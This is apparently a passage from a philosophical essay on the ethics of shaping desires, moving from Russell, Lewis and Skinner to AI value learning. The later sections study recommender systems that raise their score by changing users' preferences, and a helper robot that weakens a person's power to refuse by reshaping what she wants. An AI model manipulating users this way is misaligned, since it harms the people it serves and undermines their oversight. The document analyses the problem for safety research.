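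Parents can't help influencing a child's desires, but that doesn't entitle them to shape her however they like. They would wrong her, for example, by making her too timid ever to leave home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about other kinds of influence with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a crowded underground train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him.

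The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a *right to an open future*. A small child can't yet choose a religion, a career or a spouse, but one day she will. Adults must hold her right to make these choices in trust, and they violate it if they close off the choices before she is old enough to make them. Feinberg's idea explains why it would be wrong to raise a girl without teaching her to read, even if she never wanted to read.

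One objection is that every upbringing rules out some options. A child who practises the violin for three hours a day won't become an Olympic gymnast, and one who tries everything may not become good at anything. Trying to preserve every option might even be bad for a child. Elster remarked that people who spent every second year of their upbringing in the countryside would choose better between town and country, but would have "less substance as persons".

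So it seems more reasonable to ask that a child grow up with a decent range of options and the ability to reconsider what she was taught. This standard allows parents to raise her in a faith or teach her to be kind, but not to make the thought of leaving the faith unbearable. It also limits Russell's proposal, because a school could produce very compatible desires by keeping its pupils from learning what else they might want. The danger is greater when a government runs all the schools.

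### Five ways to end a rivalry

We can compare five ways Daniel might lose his wish to outdo Joe. Ruth might argue him out of it. He might ask a therapist for help. His primary school might have taught him not to care so much about winning. Ruth might secretly give him a drug. Or the company that runs his news feed might quietly adjust it to make him less competitive. Suppose all five work equally well and leave him with exactly the same desires. If we counted only satisfied and frustrated desires, we would have little reason to prefer one way over another, apart from cost and how many years of misery each would spare him.

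| | Did he consent? | Was it open? | Could he reverse it? | Did he use his own judgement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argument | No, but he could stop listening | Yes | Yes, if he found better arguments | Yes |
| Therapy he asked for | Yes | Yes, if the therapist explained it | Perhaps | Yes, at least in choosing it |
| Schooling | No, he was too young | It could be | Partly, as an adult | Increasingly, as he grew up |
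| Secret drug | No | No | Depends on the drug | No |
| Covertly tuned feed | Only to using the feed | No | Perhaps, if he found out | Yes, but on posts chosen to change him |

Arguing with Daniel is generally respectful, even though Ruth didn't ask his permission first. We don't normally need people's consent to give them reasons, because they can consider the reasons and reject them. She might still fail to respect him if she lectured him after he had asked her to stop. If she sulked whenever he disagreed, she would be pressuring him as well as arguing.

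Consent matters more for therapy, because some of it may work without much reasoning. Suppose the therapist trains Daniel to relax whenever he thinks about Joe's salary. This is a kind of conditioning, and it might horrify us if someone did it to him without his knowledge. But Daniel decided that he didn't want to be ruled by envy, and chose this way of getting rid of it. Elster would call this character planning, and on Mele's view it matters that Daniel arranged the treatment himself. Similarly, if Daniel had asked a doctor for the pill that Ruth gives him in secret, there would be much less to object to, even though it would act on his brain in the same way.

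But if his wife had threatened to leave unless he went, it would be less clear that the decision was his. And if the therapist took away his ambition along with his envy, because she thought he would be happier without it, she would be doing something he hadn't consented to.

Daniel doesn't consent to his schooling, but it doesn't override a settled desire, because at six he hasn't yet built his life around beating Joe. The school's methods matter more. If his teachers praised him for helping other children and let him see that losing a race was not a disaster, he could later decide whether he agreed with what they did. If they humiliated every boy who tried to win, they might leave him with a fear of winning that he couldn't reason about. That fear would make him less able to reconsider what he was taught, and it could close off careers he might have wanted.

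An antidote would not make Ruth's secret drug acceptable. It would limit the damage if the change turned out badly, but Ruth would still have taken the decision away from Daniel. He also can't ask for an antidote to a drug he doesn't know about. Even if Ruth told him, he might refuse it because the drug had changed what he wants, as Helen would after someone slipped the pill into her tea. Reversibility therefore protects people less against changes of desire than against most other changes, such as an unwanted tattoo, which a person can go on hating.

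Colburn's notion of covert influence doesn't quite capture what is wrong with the drug. A subliminal advertisement for ice cream works only if we don't notice it, but the drug would end Daniel's rivalry even if he knew about it. Ruth hides it only because he might say no. Colburn claims that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is enough, so he can still condemn her. But his reason would have to be that she ignored Daniel's judgement, whether or not her method depended on secrecy.

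The news feed is the hardest of the five to assess. Suppose it shows Daniel fewer posts about Joe's promotions and more stories about brothers who became friends late in life. Every story is true, nobody pressures him, and he thinks about what he reads. In some ways this resembles Ruth leaving well-chosen books around his house. But Daniel would soon suspect his sister, and could ask her. He takes the feed for a rough picture of what is going on, so he has no reason to wonder why so many brothers are making up. His judgement is working properly on evidence that someone selected to change him.

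The company could remove most of this objection by telling him. If the feed had a setting marked "make me less competitive" and Daniel switched it on, he would be doing much the same as when he went to the therapist. If the company refused to offer the setting because too few people would choose it, their unwillingness would be a good reason not to apply it to them secretly.

Daniel's desires might also change without anyone intending it. Franklin and colleagues describe how recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, can alter preferences as a side effect. The system shows Daniel whatever he is likely to click on. What he clicks on affects what he comes to like, which affects what he clicks on next. A system built only to keep him reading could make him less envious of Joe in this way, or just as easily more envious, if envy kept him reading longer.

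Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several answers, including that manipulation doesn't require intention, that it does require intention and so the system can't manipulate anyone, and that the system manipulates people only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk's view seems most useful here. He thinks we manipulate people when we influence them without caring whether our method shows them reasons for doing or feeling what we want. On a related view, a company that took no care over how its system influenced Daniel would be manipulating him even if it had never thought about his brother. Lawmakers who want to ban manipulative systems will have to decide whether such carelessness counts as manipulation.

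The company owes Daniel more care once it knows what its feed is doing to him, whether or not we call it manipulation. It could warn him, or let him choose how the feed selects the posts he sees. If it says nothing because the change seems good for him, it is in much the same position as Ruth with her drug. If Daniel ever finds out, he may be glad to be rid of his envy and still wonder which of his other desires someone has changed.

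## Who would decide which desires people should have?

Ruth wanted to change one brother, whom she knew well, but Russell wanted schools and other institutions to encourage some desires and discourage others in everybody. Someone would have to decide which desires to encourage. In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, a page after making the proposal, Russell warned that science had made it possible to build whole societies on a plan "conceived in some man's head". He wrote that people who fall in love with such a system forget the elementary claims of the individual.

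### Russell's warnings

Russell had worried about this for thirty years. In *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), he predicted that physiologists would learn to control people's emotions, perhaps through the glands. Governments could then use injections or diet to make the children of the powerful fit to command and the children of workers ready to obey. He expected the officials in charge to have no more sense than the people who ran education in his own day.

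He also noticed that reformers mistakenly imagine that people like themselves will carry out their reforms. His example was selective breeding. Scientists hoped it would produce more people of the kind they admired, but Russell thought that the average official would do the choosing, and might make bishops and prime ministers the fathers of half the next generation. Similarly, if a psychologist discovered how to make children kinder, school inspectors might use her method to make them quieter.

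Russell went on to imagine a secret society of physiologists who kidnap all the world's rulers on the same day and inject them with benevolence. He thought this would save the world, but that the physiologists would do it only if they were already kind. Otherwise they would rather win titles and fortunes by injecting army recruits with ferocity.

This seems too pessimistic in one way, because people who are only fairly kind may still want their children to be kinder. But Russell also overlooked that selfish people can benefit from other people's kindness. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two selfish players get 1 each. Suppose a selfish ruler stays selfish but makes his subject care equally about both payoffs. He defects and gets 5, while she cooperates and gets 0. The total payoff has risen from 2 to 5, although she gets less than before. She doesn't mind, because she now values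 his 5 as much as she would value her own.

By *The Scientific Outlook* (1931), Russell was willing to assume that the rulers of a scientific state would be honourable and well informed, with excellent purposes. He still expected them to interfere more and more in other people's lives, because people with enough self-restraint to leave others alone seldom rise to power. In the society he described, future rulers learn initiative and argue with their teachers, while everyone else learns to be docile, punctual, thoughtless and, above all, contented. The workers have short hours, no fear of poverty and endless amusements. A worker's child who is as clever as the rulers may join them, but if he stays loyal to his old friends, the rulers reluctantly kill him.

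A reviewer in The Spectator (1931) doubted Russell's prediction. The reviewer argued that no science of education or breeding could yet produce such an elite, and that communists, who were likely to influence any scientific state, opposed a society so divided by class. The review concluded that Russell was really preaching a sermon. The point about education still has some force, since even an official Chinese curriculum persuaded only a minority of the students who didn't already agree with it. But we can use Russell's scientific society to test his later ethics whether or not anyone could build it.

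### Is the warning consistent with the proposal?

Most people in the scientific society get what they want. The workers want light work and amusement, and the rulers want to run things, so their desires can largely be satisfied together. The society seems to do rather well by the standard Russell proposed in 1954.

He could have pointed to the desires that it frustrates. The rulers have to give up love and close friendship, and he thought this would make them cruel. But he added that they might find drugs to make people bear anything. His main complaint was that there would be pleasure but no joy. If good is the satisfaction of desire, this is an objection only if joyful people satisfy more desires or stronger ones. Perhaps they do, but then the rulers have a reason to give the workers stronger desires, as long as they can satisfy those too, and no reason to stop deciding what the workers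 should want.

Desires can be jointly satisfiable without being uniform. Russell's cotton grower and cloth maker want different careers, and neither gets in the other's way. In 1954, Russell also wrote that human excellence has a solitary side as well as a social one, and that poets, mystics and scientific discoverers are most alive when they aren't thinking about the rest of mankind. So his proposal is consistent with his warning if schools discourage only desires that thwart other people, such as hatred. But someone has to decide which desires those are, and the townspeople who want everyone to worship alike would say that the dissenter is thwarting them.

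In *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), Russell had discussed how to restrain the people who make such decisions. He imagined psychologists trying out ways to convince schoolchildren that snow is black. They discover that the influence of home gets in the way, that they must start before the age of ten, and that songs are very effective. The government never lets people know how they came by their convictions. He thought some of the worst tyrannies had begun with progressives so impressed by their own wisdom and goodness that they expected to create a paradise once in power.

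Russell thought democracy was "necessary but not sufficient" to prevent this, and that governments must also respect individuals. He didn't think individual rights were absolute, but he thought people in power were much too ready to see each case as an exception. He also wanted to divide power among many bodies, so that every energetic person could hope to influence at least one.

He took some comfort from the fact that dictatorships treat new ideas as heresy and so fall behind in science. Germany might have won the war, he thought, if Hitler had been able to tolerate Jewish physicists. But this weakness would help only while free countries existed to compete with dictatorships, and he feared that a worldwide dictatorship might last.

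These safeguards would prevent any single ministry from setting the aims of every school. They would probably allow a charity to send volunteers to take children to the zoo in the hope of making them more generous. But the safeguards only limit the planners and don't specify what they should aim at.

### Lewis's Conditioners

The British writer C. S. Lewis thought that planners of this kind would have nothing to guide them except their own impulses. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including each generation's power over later ones. If scientists ever mastered human nature, one generation could settle the values of all its successors, and the decision would probably be made by a few hundred people, whom Lewis called the Conditioners.

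Parents and teachers have always shaped children, but Lewis thought they did so under moral standards that applied to them too. He compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in an essay on the book. A father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and tells his son so, is passing on what he takes to be the truth. If he doesn't believe it but says it because he finds it useful for young men to think so, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about.

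The Conditioners can't be like the sincere father, because they regard moral beliefs as products they know how to make. They can't consult their own sense of duty to decide whether future people should have one, because their own is also in question. The same is true of benevolence and concern for posterity. Lewis concluded that once they had set all these aside, they could only do whatever they happened to want most, which would be kind only by luck.

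But people don't have to set a value aside when they learn what causes it. A woman may discover that hormones explain much of her love for her baby, and love him no less. If she could choose whether her descendants would love their babies, she would surely choose that they should, partly because she loves her own. Russell could say that the Conditioners, like everyone else, have only their desires to guide them, and that some of our desires are for other people's good.

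Lewis would probably reply that her choice is still arbitrary, because a Conditioner with colder impulses would have as much right to choose the opposite. Carlsmith thinks there are two real worries here if objective moral truths exist. Conditioners who didn't believe in these truths might act wrongly. Even if they acted rightly, they would see themselves as imposing their own wills rather than following a standard that applied equally to them and to the people they were shaping. Carlsmith isn't confident that there are no such truths.

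Belief in a common standard may protect people less than Lewis hoped. The townspeople think they are saving the dissenter's soul, which makes them harder to argue with than if they only disliked him. Lewis allowed people to reform traditional morality only if they already lived by it and understood its spirit. This rule would restrain a planner who wanted to start from nothing, but it offers less to people whom the tradition has treated badly, since they may be the least willing to live by it.

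Lewis's point that people can't vote on the values an earlier generation gives them doesn't depend on objective values. Russell's first safeguard, democracy, can protect the living from a powerful minority, but it doesn't give a vote to people who haven't been born. Carlsmith points out that even a worldwide democratic decision would involve very few people compared with all those who came later. He is thinking of artificial intelligence, which he believes could put people now alive in something like the Conditioners' position.

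### Skinner's reply

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that somebody or something always conditions people. In his novel *Walden Two* (1948), a community of about a thousand people brings up its children to be free of envy. The children practise tolerating small frustrations, such as standing hungry in front of a bowl of soup, until these hardly bother them. The adults do as they like, but the designers have made sure that they like what is good for the community. This is a very thorough version of Russell's proposal.

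Skinner defended the idea in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971). He argued that people's surroundings shape their behaviour by rewarding some acts and punishing others, whether or not anyone intends it. If a school refuses to influence what its pupils want, advertisers, other children and chance will influence them instead. He also replied directly to Lewis that science was abolishing only the idea of an inner person whose choices have no causes, and that he was glad to be rid of it.

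He was right that doing nothing isn't neutral. A government that bans toy advertisements during children's programmes affects what children want, but so did the companies that ran them. Even so, one planner can still be worse than many uncoordinated influences. If a girl's parents, friends and teachers want different things for her, she learns that people disagree and can compare what they say. She loses this if a single body controls all of them. We can therefore let many people make small, deliberate attempts to shape desires without letting anyone plan them all.

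Skinner accepted some safeguards. He preferred rewards to punishments, and he wanted planners to live under the same conditions as everyone else, so that they would suffer from their own mistakes. The Planners in *Walden Two* have no special privileges, although the members don't elect them. He also relied on what he called *countercontrol*, in which people who are badly treated resist or leave. But people resist only if they mind how others treat them. A planner who is good at producing contentment therefore gets fewer complaints, and is less likely to learn that something is wrong.

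Skinner also needed to say what the planners should aim at, and his answer was roughly the survival of their culture. He admitted that he had no good reason to offer someone who didn't care about this, and added that if a culture hadn't taught its members to care, so much the worse for the culture. This would not have satisfied Lewis, whose Conditioners have to decide whether people should care about survival and so can't settle the matter by pointing out that people already do.

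### What dissenters are for

John Stuart Mill gave a reason for even wise planners to be cautious. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that we need people who disagree with us because we may be wrong. For the same reason, he thought we need people to live in different ways, so that we can see how each way of life turns out. He feared that a state that educated everyone would make them all alike, so he wanted any state-run schools to be one experiment among many.

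Invented numbers can illustrate the value of this. Suppose planners must choose between two kinds of upbringing, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the first is better. A generation scores 1 if everyone gets the better upbringing and 0 if everyone gets the worse one. If the planners give everyone the first kind for ten generations, the expected total is 8.

Now suppose that a tenth of families use the second kind in the first generation. The expected score for that generation falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. But if everyone can then see which upbringing is better and adopts it, each of the other nine generations scores 1, and the expected total is 9.74. The dissenting families are probably choosing the worse upbringing, but later generations benefit considerably from being able to compare the two.

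This works only if people can tell which upbringing is better. Farmers can compare two kinds of wheat by weighing the harvest. Two upbringings that produce different desires are harder to compare, because people raised each way may prefer their own, as Helen would have preferred whichever life she was leading. And if the planners have also taught everyone to be content, people may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

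Even under Russell's definition, something can have gone wrong when everyone is satisfied, because people can harmonise their desires on something that leaves them less satisfied than they could have been, or that stops working when circumstances change. Suppose everyone on an island wants to grow potatoes as their grandparents did. Their desires don't conflict, but when a blight arrives it frustrates all of them at once, and nobody has ever taken an interest in fishing, which might have given them another source of food.

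Mill's argument gives us more reason to protect some desires than others. We don't need to keep some people cruel to find out what is wrong with cruelty. A school can discourage hatred and still let its pupils argue about whether a particular feeling is hatred or justified anger. The argument is much stronger against schools that try to decide which careers, faiths or pleasures their pupils should care about.

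### Moral enhancement

Philosophers have taken up these questions again in a debate about *moral enhancement*, which usually means using drugs or other biomedical methods to improve people's motives. Nobody has shown that a drug can do this reliably, so the debate is about what we should do if one could.

The best-known case for biomedical moral enhancement is Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that our moral feelings evolved in small groups, so we care mainly about people close to us and about the near future. This became more dangerous once a few people could kill millions and billions of small acts could change the climate. Since moral education has worked slowly, they think we should also look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In a 2008 article, they suggested that a safe and effective method should be compulsory,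 like schooling, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer.

Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, would destroy the world if they could. If a moral enhancement drug were voluntary and only a tenth of them took it, at least 7,200 would remain dangerous. Even if it were compulsory and worked on 99 per cent of them, 80 would remain dangerous, and it would take only one to destroy the world. So we would still have to keep the means of destruction out of people's hands. Moral enhancement looks more useful for problems like climate change, where it would help if many people became slightly less selfish.

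The philosopher John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that people must be free to do wrong. He took the idea from *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes people able to stand but free to fall. Harris argued that there would be no virtue in choosing well if we couldn't choose badly. He thought we should rely mainly on reasoning and education to make people better.

Persson and Savulescu replied that kind people already find it hard to be cruel, and that nobody thinks they are less free than the rest of us. This seems a good answer if a drug only makes more people like them, but it doesn't show that a government may give people the drug without their consent. Mele's example of Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed into working harder, suggests that we can wrong someone by giving her a trait that would be admirable if she had developed it herself. A government would also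 have to choose how much sympathy people should have, and more isn't always better, since a very sympathetic juror may acquit a charming swindler.

The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield extended the case for compulsion in *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2019), arguing that if a government is justified in making moral enhancement compulsory, it should do so secretly. He regards compulsory moral enhancement as a matter of public health, and thinks a secret programme would interfere less with people's liberty than an open one, because officials wouldn't have to threaten anyone who refused and people could go on pursuing the lives they valued.

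Many people will reply that they have a right to know what their government puts into their bodies. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the drug made some people ill, their doctors wouldn't know what to look for, and nobody can vote against a programme they don't know about. Crutchfield's defenders might suggest that voters could approve secret treatment in advance, much as they accept unannounced tax inspections. But taxpayers who dislike the inspections can vote to abolish them, whereas if the drug makes voters more cooperative, it may also make them less inclined to end the programme.

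### Benevolent planners

Persson and Savulescu recognise that morally imperfect people would have to develop and use these methods, which is close to Russell's problem about the physiologists. Perhaps the planners could take the drug first. Suppose they do, and that voters elected them, they treat everyone openly and they want only what is good for people. This answers Russell's fear of selfish rulers, and the planners would live under their own plan, as Skinner wanted.

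The planners would still find it hard to tell whether they had made a mistake. If the drug made everyone a little too meek, the planners would be too meek as well, and might see nothing wrong. They could leave some people untreated for comparison, as the researchers did with the German children. This would show whether treated people quarrelled less or gave more to charity, but not whether the drug had made them kinder or just more submissive. The untreated might say that the others had lost something, while the treated might pity anyone who still got so angry.

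Benevolent planners therefore have a reason to prefer methods that leave people able to criticise the result. A teacher can encourage children to share and also let them read authors who praise ambition and rivalry. Parents who dislike her methods can choose another school. Some of the children will then grow up with desires that conflict with other people's, and a planner who adopts this safeguard has to accept those conflicts.

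## Why does a machine that learns preferences have a reason to change them?

A machine might change what people want even though nobody decided that it should. Suppose a company builds a machine to give people what they want and scores it by how satisfied they are. The machine can raise its score by finding out what people want and providing it, or by changing their desires into ones that are easier to satisfy.

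### How machines learn what people want

Designers usually give an AI system a fixed objective, such as avoiding collisions for a self-driving car. But passengers also want to arrive on time without feeling sick. Quanta Magazine reports that very cautious cars drive too slowly, brake too often, and stall in the street because of things like a blowing plastic bag. Listing everything passengers care about is hard, and saying how much each thing matters is harder.

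*Value learning* is an attempt to avoid writing the list. The designers build a machine that infers what people want from what they do and say, and then acts on those inferences. In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, a machine tries different actions and repeats those that score well on a given measure, such as points in a video game. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it starts with a person's actions and works out what the person seems to be aiming at. When a robot at the University of Texas first watches someone put a fork beside a plate, it can't tell whether forks go to the left of plates or on that spot on the table. It learns which after a few demonstrations.

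People make mistakes, so their actions can be misleading about what they want. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a machine that watches someone lose at chess. If the machine assumes that the player is perfectly rational, it may conclude that she wanted to lose. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can infer from a person's behaviour both how rational she is and what she wants without making some further assumption.

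In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed designing machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour would be their ultimate source of information about them.

He wants machines to be uncertain because an uncertain machine has a reason to let people stop it. Quanta Magazine illustrates this with a game in which a robot called Robbie can book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with an average of 10, and booking nothing is worth 0. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60 per cent chance that she would like the room, in which case it would be worth 30 to her on average. So if Robbie asks first and Harriet can refuse, the expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared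 with 10 if Robbie books the room without asking.

The game assumes that Harriet's preferences stay the same. Suppose instead that Robbie could spend a month showing her pictures of grand hotels, which would make her value the room 20 units more. Her value for it would then range from −20 to 80. She would accept 80 per cent of the time, at an average value of 40, so asking her would be worth 0.8 × 40 = 32. Robbie would still ask her and obey if she refused. But her right to refuse would protect her less, because Robbie would have changed what she was likely to refuse.

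### Stuart Russell's worry and his answer

Stuart Russell saw this problem himself, and wrote that an intelligent machine might modify people's preferences simply to make them "easier to satisfy". His main example is social media, where companies design systems to get as many clicks as possible. Such a system can get clicks by showing each user what she already likes, but it can get more by making her more predictable, and he thinks that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. He later compared this with the way culture and propaganda shape people's preferences so that they comply with those in power.

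Whether a machine has this reason depends on what it means to realise someone's preferences. On the satisfaction reading described earlier, a household robot could succeed by turning Irene, the would-be pianist, into a gardener. On the object reading, this would fail, because Irene wanted a concert career and a garden doesn't give her one.

Stuart Russell seems closer to the object reading when he writes that machines should implement the current preferences of current people. If a robot considers only what Irene wants now, including what she now wants for her future, making her a contented gardener usually gains it nothing. But companies often score a system by adding up its results over many days and judging each day's results by the person's preferences on that day, which gives the system a reason to change those preferences.

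Stuart Russell thinks it is impossible to forbid machines to change anyone's preferences, since any useful robot will affect what people want. If a robot cooks well, for example, its owner may lose her taste for restaurants. He suggests that machines should instead learn people's *meta-preferences*, by which he means their preferences about which processes may change what they want.

Stuart Russell asks about processes of preference change because a wish for a particular change often expresses a preference the person already has. If Harriet says she would like to want less cake, she already prefers a future in which she eats less of it, and she needs help acting on that preference. By contrast, someone may expect travelling or thinking hard about life to improve their preferences without knowing what the new ones will be. Russell calls such processes *preference-neutral*. He admits that some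 people will dispute the label, and that being neutral isn't enough, since few people expect to improve their preferences by hitting themselves on the head.

This seems a good answer to Robbie's hotel pictures, which push Harriet in one direction to get a higher score. But it works only if designers treat meta-preferences differently from other preferences. Otherwise the machine could outweigh or remove them, as the landlord's hypnotist could with Maria's wish not to be hypnotised.

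Meta-preferences are also difficult to learn from behaviour. A machine may be able to tell from Harriet's clicks that she likes pictures of hotels, but not whether she minds being softened up, because she doesn't know that it is happening. The machine could ask her, but according to Franklin and colleagues, companies that run recommender systems have mostly stopped using even users' ratings, because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do.

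### A reader and her news

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of machines that can change people's preferences. It extends the standard model of a machine's decisions, the *Markov decision process*, which has states of the world, actions the machine can take, a rule for how actions change the state, and a score for each action. In the new model, the score also depends on the person's preferences, and the machine's actions can change those preferences as well as the state.

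For example, imagine a news service that chooses what to send a reader called Priya each day. We can describe her case, with invented numbers, as follows:

- The state is the number of days in a row on which she has read outrage.
- The service has two actions: it can send her balanced news or outrage.
- She starts with her first preferences, by which a day of balanced news is worth 5 to her and a day of outrage is worth 2.
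- After five days of outrage her preferences change for good. Outrage is then worth 9 a day, and balanced news bores her and is worth only 1.

If the service sends her balanced news for 30 days, it scores 30 × 5 = 150. If it sends outrage throughout, it scores 2 a day for five days and 9 a day for the other twenty-five, which comes to 10 + 225 = 235. But this score depends on whose preferences we use:

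| | Balanced news for 30 days | Outrage for 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By her first preferences | 150 | 60 |
| By her changed preferences | 30 | 270 |
| By the preferences she has each day | 150 | 235 |

The first two rows resemble the table for Helen, the barrister who could become a farmer, because each course is better by the preferences that go with it. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no course is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The third row shows what they call *real-time reward*. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this measure, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

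The third row also resembles Bykvist's rule that we should judge each life by what the person would think of it while leading it. The rule was attractive when Helen was choosing for herself. But if someone else builds a machine to follow the rule, and leaves out Bykvist's tests for whether a preference is rational and autonomous, the machine scores well by giving Priya whichever preferences it can satisfy best.

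The calculation assumes that 9 after the change means the same as 9 before it. Philosophers find such comparisons difficult, as we saw with Helen, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they are controversial. A company can avoid the difficulty by counting clicks. It can compare the number of Priya's clicks before and after her preferences change without asking whether she is any more satisfied.

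The model's "preferences" include more than desires. Carroll and colleagues define them, roughly, as whatever current methods would infer from how a person evaluates the machine's actions, and those evaluations also depend on the person's beliefs, moods and temptations. If outrage convinces Priya that a civil war is coming, she may click out of fear, even though her desire to be safe hasn't changed. The service would get the same score whether it frightened her or changed her desires.

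Carroll and colleagues define what it means for a machine to have a reason to change someone's preferences, without assuming that the machine has motives. They compare how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the machine had done nothing. There is an *incentive* for influence if every course of action with the highest possible score makes the two differ. So a news service can have an incentive to change Priya's preferences even if its programmers have never thought about them, and even if the change is only a side effect of what scores best.

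### How far ahead the machine looks

Changing Priya's preferences lowers the service's score at first. On each of the first five days, the service scores 2 when it could have scored 5, so it loses 15 in all. After that, outrage scores 9 a day, which is 4 more than the service would otherwise have scored. It recovers the loss after another 15/4 = 3.75 days, so changing her preferences raises its total score if it is maximising over more than 8.75 days. Carroll and colleagues call the period over which the service maximises its score the *horizon*.

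| Horizon | Balanced news | Outrage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 days | 20 | 8 |
| 8 days | 40 | 37 |
| 9 days | 45 | 46 |
| 30 days | 150 | 235 |

With a horizon of four days, the service doesn't have time to change her preferences. With eight days it does, but it can't make up the score it loses while changing them. With nine or more, it scores higher by changing them.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the machine can sustain a higher average daily score after changing the person than it could by never changing her, then over a long enough horizon, every best course of action changes her. In Priya's case, the averages are 9 with the change and 5 without it. Any score the machine loses by making the change doesn't affect the result, because it loses that score once and gains every day afterwards.

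So Priya can't protect herself just by disliking outrage, because her dislike only delays the point at which changing her becomes worthwhile. Suppose she hates it so much that each of the first five days scores −50. The service then loses 275 by changing her and needs 275/4 = 68.75 days to recover, so the change is worthwhile from the seventy-fourth day onwards. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example in which an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores −100 by his original preferences, but each later one scores 100, so the influence is worthwhile from the third step.

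Trying to change readers can raise the average score even if it works on only some of them. Suppose that five days of outrage change some readers and leave others as they were, and that the service can tell at once which is which. The unchanged readers have had five unpleasant days for no benefit. The service returns them to balanced news and scores 10 + 125 = 135 for each of them over 30 days. If *p* is the proportion of readers who change, the average score is 135 + 100*p*, which is greater than 150 when *p* is above 15 per cent. Over 300 days, the proportion needed falls to slightly more than 1 per cent.

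A short horizon would stop the service from changing Priya, but it can hide the long-term costs of other kinds of influence. Suppose a misleading headline scores 8 today but makes Priya trust the service less, so that everything it sends her afterwards scores 3. A service that looks only one day ahead will send the headline, because 8 is more than 5. One that looks thirty days ahead won't send it today, because 8 + 29 × 3 = 95 is less than 30 × 5 = 150. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait of this kind.

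A short horizon can also leave people stuck with preferences they already have. If Priya's friends have given her a taste for outrage, a service that plans one day ahead will keep showing her outrage, because it scores 9 and balanced news scores 1. There may be no horizon that removes every bad incentive, since designers who lengthen it to discourage clickbait may give the service time to change what its readers want.

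### Many people at once

Stuart Russell suggests, as Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*, that a machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences instead of being given a single set of values. The machine would then maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. He says that any decision affecting people with conflicting preferences requires trade-offs, whoever makes it.

But trade-offs are necessary only as long as people's preferences stay the same. Suppose a town has one empty plot of land. Sixty residents want a park, forty want a football pitch, and getting what they want is worth 10 a year to each of them. With these preferences, the best choice is a park, which scores 600. Now suppose the machine that advises the council also writes the town newsletter, and can bring people round to the other side's plan with a strength of 8. The possibilities are:

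| Whose preferences change | What the town builds | Score per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's | A park | 60 × 10 = 600 |
| The forty football fans' | A park | 600 + 40 × 8 = 920 |
| The sixty park lovers' | A football pitch | 400 + 60 × 8 = 880 |

With only one plot, the machine scores highest by making the football fans want a park. As in Priya's case, its score may be lower while it changes them, but it then gains 320 every year. A second plot would raise the score to 1,000 by satisfying everyone as they are. If the town can't get one, the machine has a reason to make the residents' desires compatible.

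Bertrand Russell made this argument in 1954, but he expected people to draw the conclusion themselves and act on it through schools and other institutions, where others could object. In the town, nobody has to draw the conclusion, because the council only needs to score the machine on total satisfaction and let it choose what to print.

The machine would also face the problem of the dissenter. It changes the football fans because there are fewer of them, and it would change a religious minority for the same reason. In the same reply, Stuart Russell says that if someone's religion required killing you, your right to life would outweigh it every time. Most people would agree, but maximising a sum of utilities can't guarantee that, because enough believers with strong enough desires would outweigh one person's wish to live. To guarantee it, the machine must follow some other rule as well.

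Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could apply to a whole group if we replaced one person's preferences with the combined preferences of the group. But someone who looked only at the combined preferences would see that support for the park had risen in the town, and would not see that the machine had influenced forty particular people.

However, whether a machine has a reason to reduce conflict depends on which desires count towards its score. A news service can send Priya and her neighbour different stories, so what they want to read never conflicts. It might score 9 a day from each of them by making each furious about the other's political party. Their desires as readers would be compatible, but their desires about who should govern the country might conflict more than before. A company that scores its system on clicks has a reason to make people easy to satisfy as readers,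 but no reason to care whether they can live together.

Stuart Russell does consider changing people's preferences on purpose. He asks whether we should use education to increase the weight people give to others' welfare (the weight *a* in the prisoner's dilemma) and to reduce sadism, pride and envy, and whether machines should help. He finds the idea tempting but advises "extreme caution". Later in the book he suggests that people may need a cultural change, perhaps with machines' help, to avoid becoming too dependent on machines. He treats these as decisions for people to make, but a machine scored on total satisfaction could start changing preferences in its own way before people had decided.

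### Evidence from simulations and from people

None of these calculations shows that any machine has changed what people want. Priya and the town are invented, and so are the examples in Carroll and colleagues' paper, which show how particular ways of scoring a machine go wrong. Carroll and colleagues leave the study of these incentives with data from real people to later work.

Researchers can learn a little more from simulations, in which they program artificial users whose tastes respond to what they see and then train a recommender system on them. Carroll and colleagues cite one such simulation by Farquhar and others (2022). It concerned a popular idea for making systems safer, which is to train them so that they get no credit for changing their users. The hope is that any changes the systems still cause will be harmless accidents, but this hope failed for the simulated recommender.

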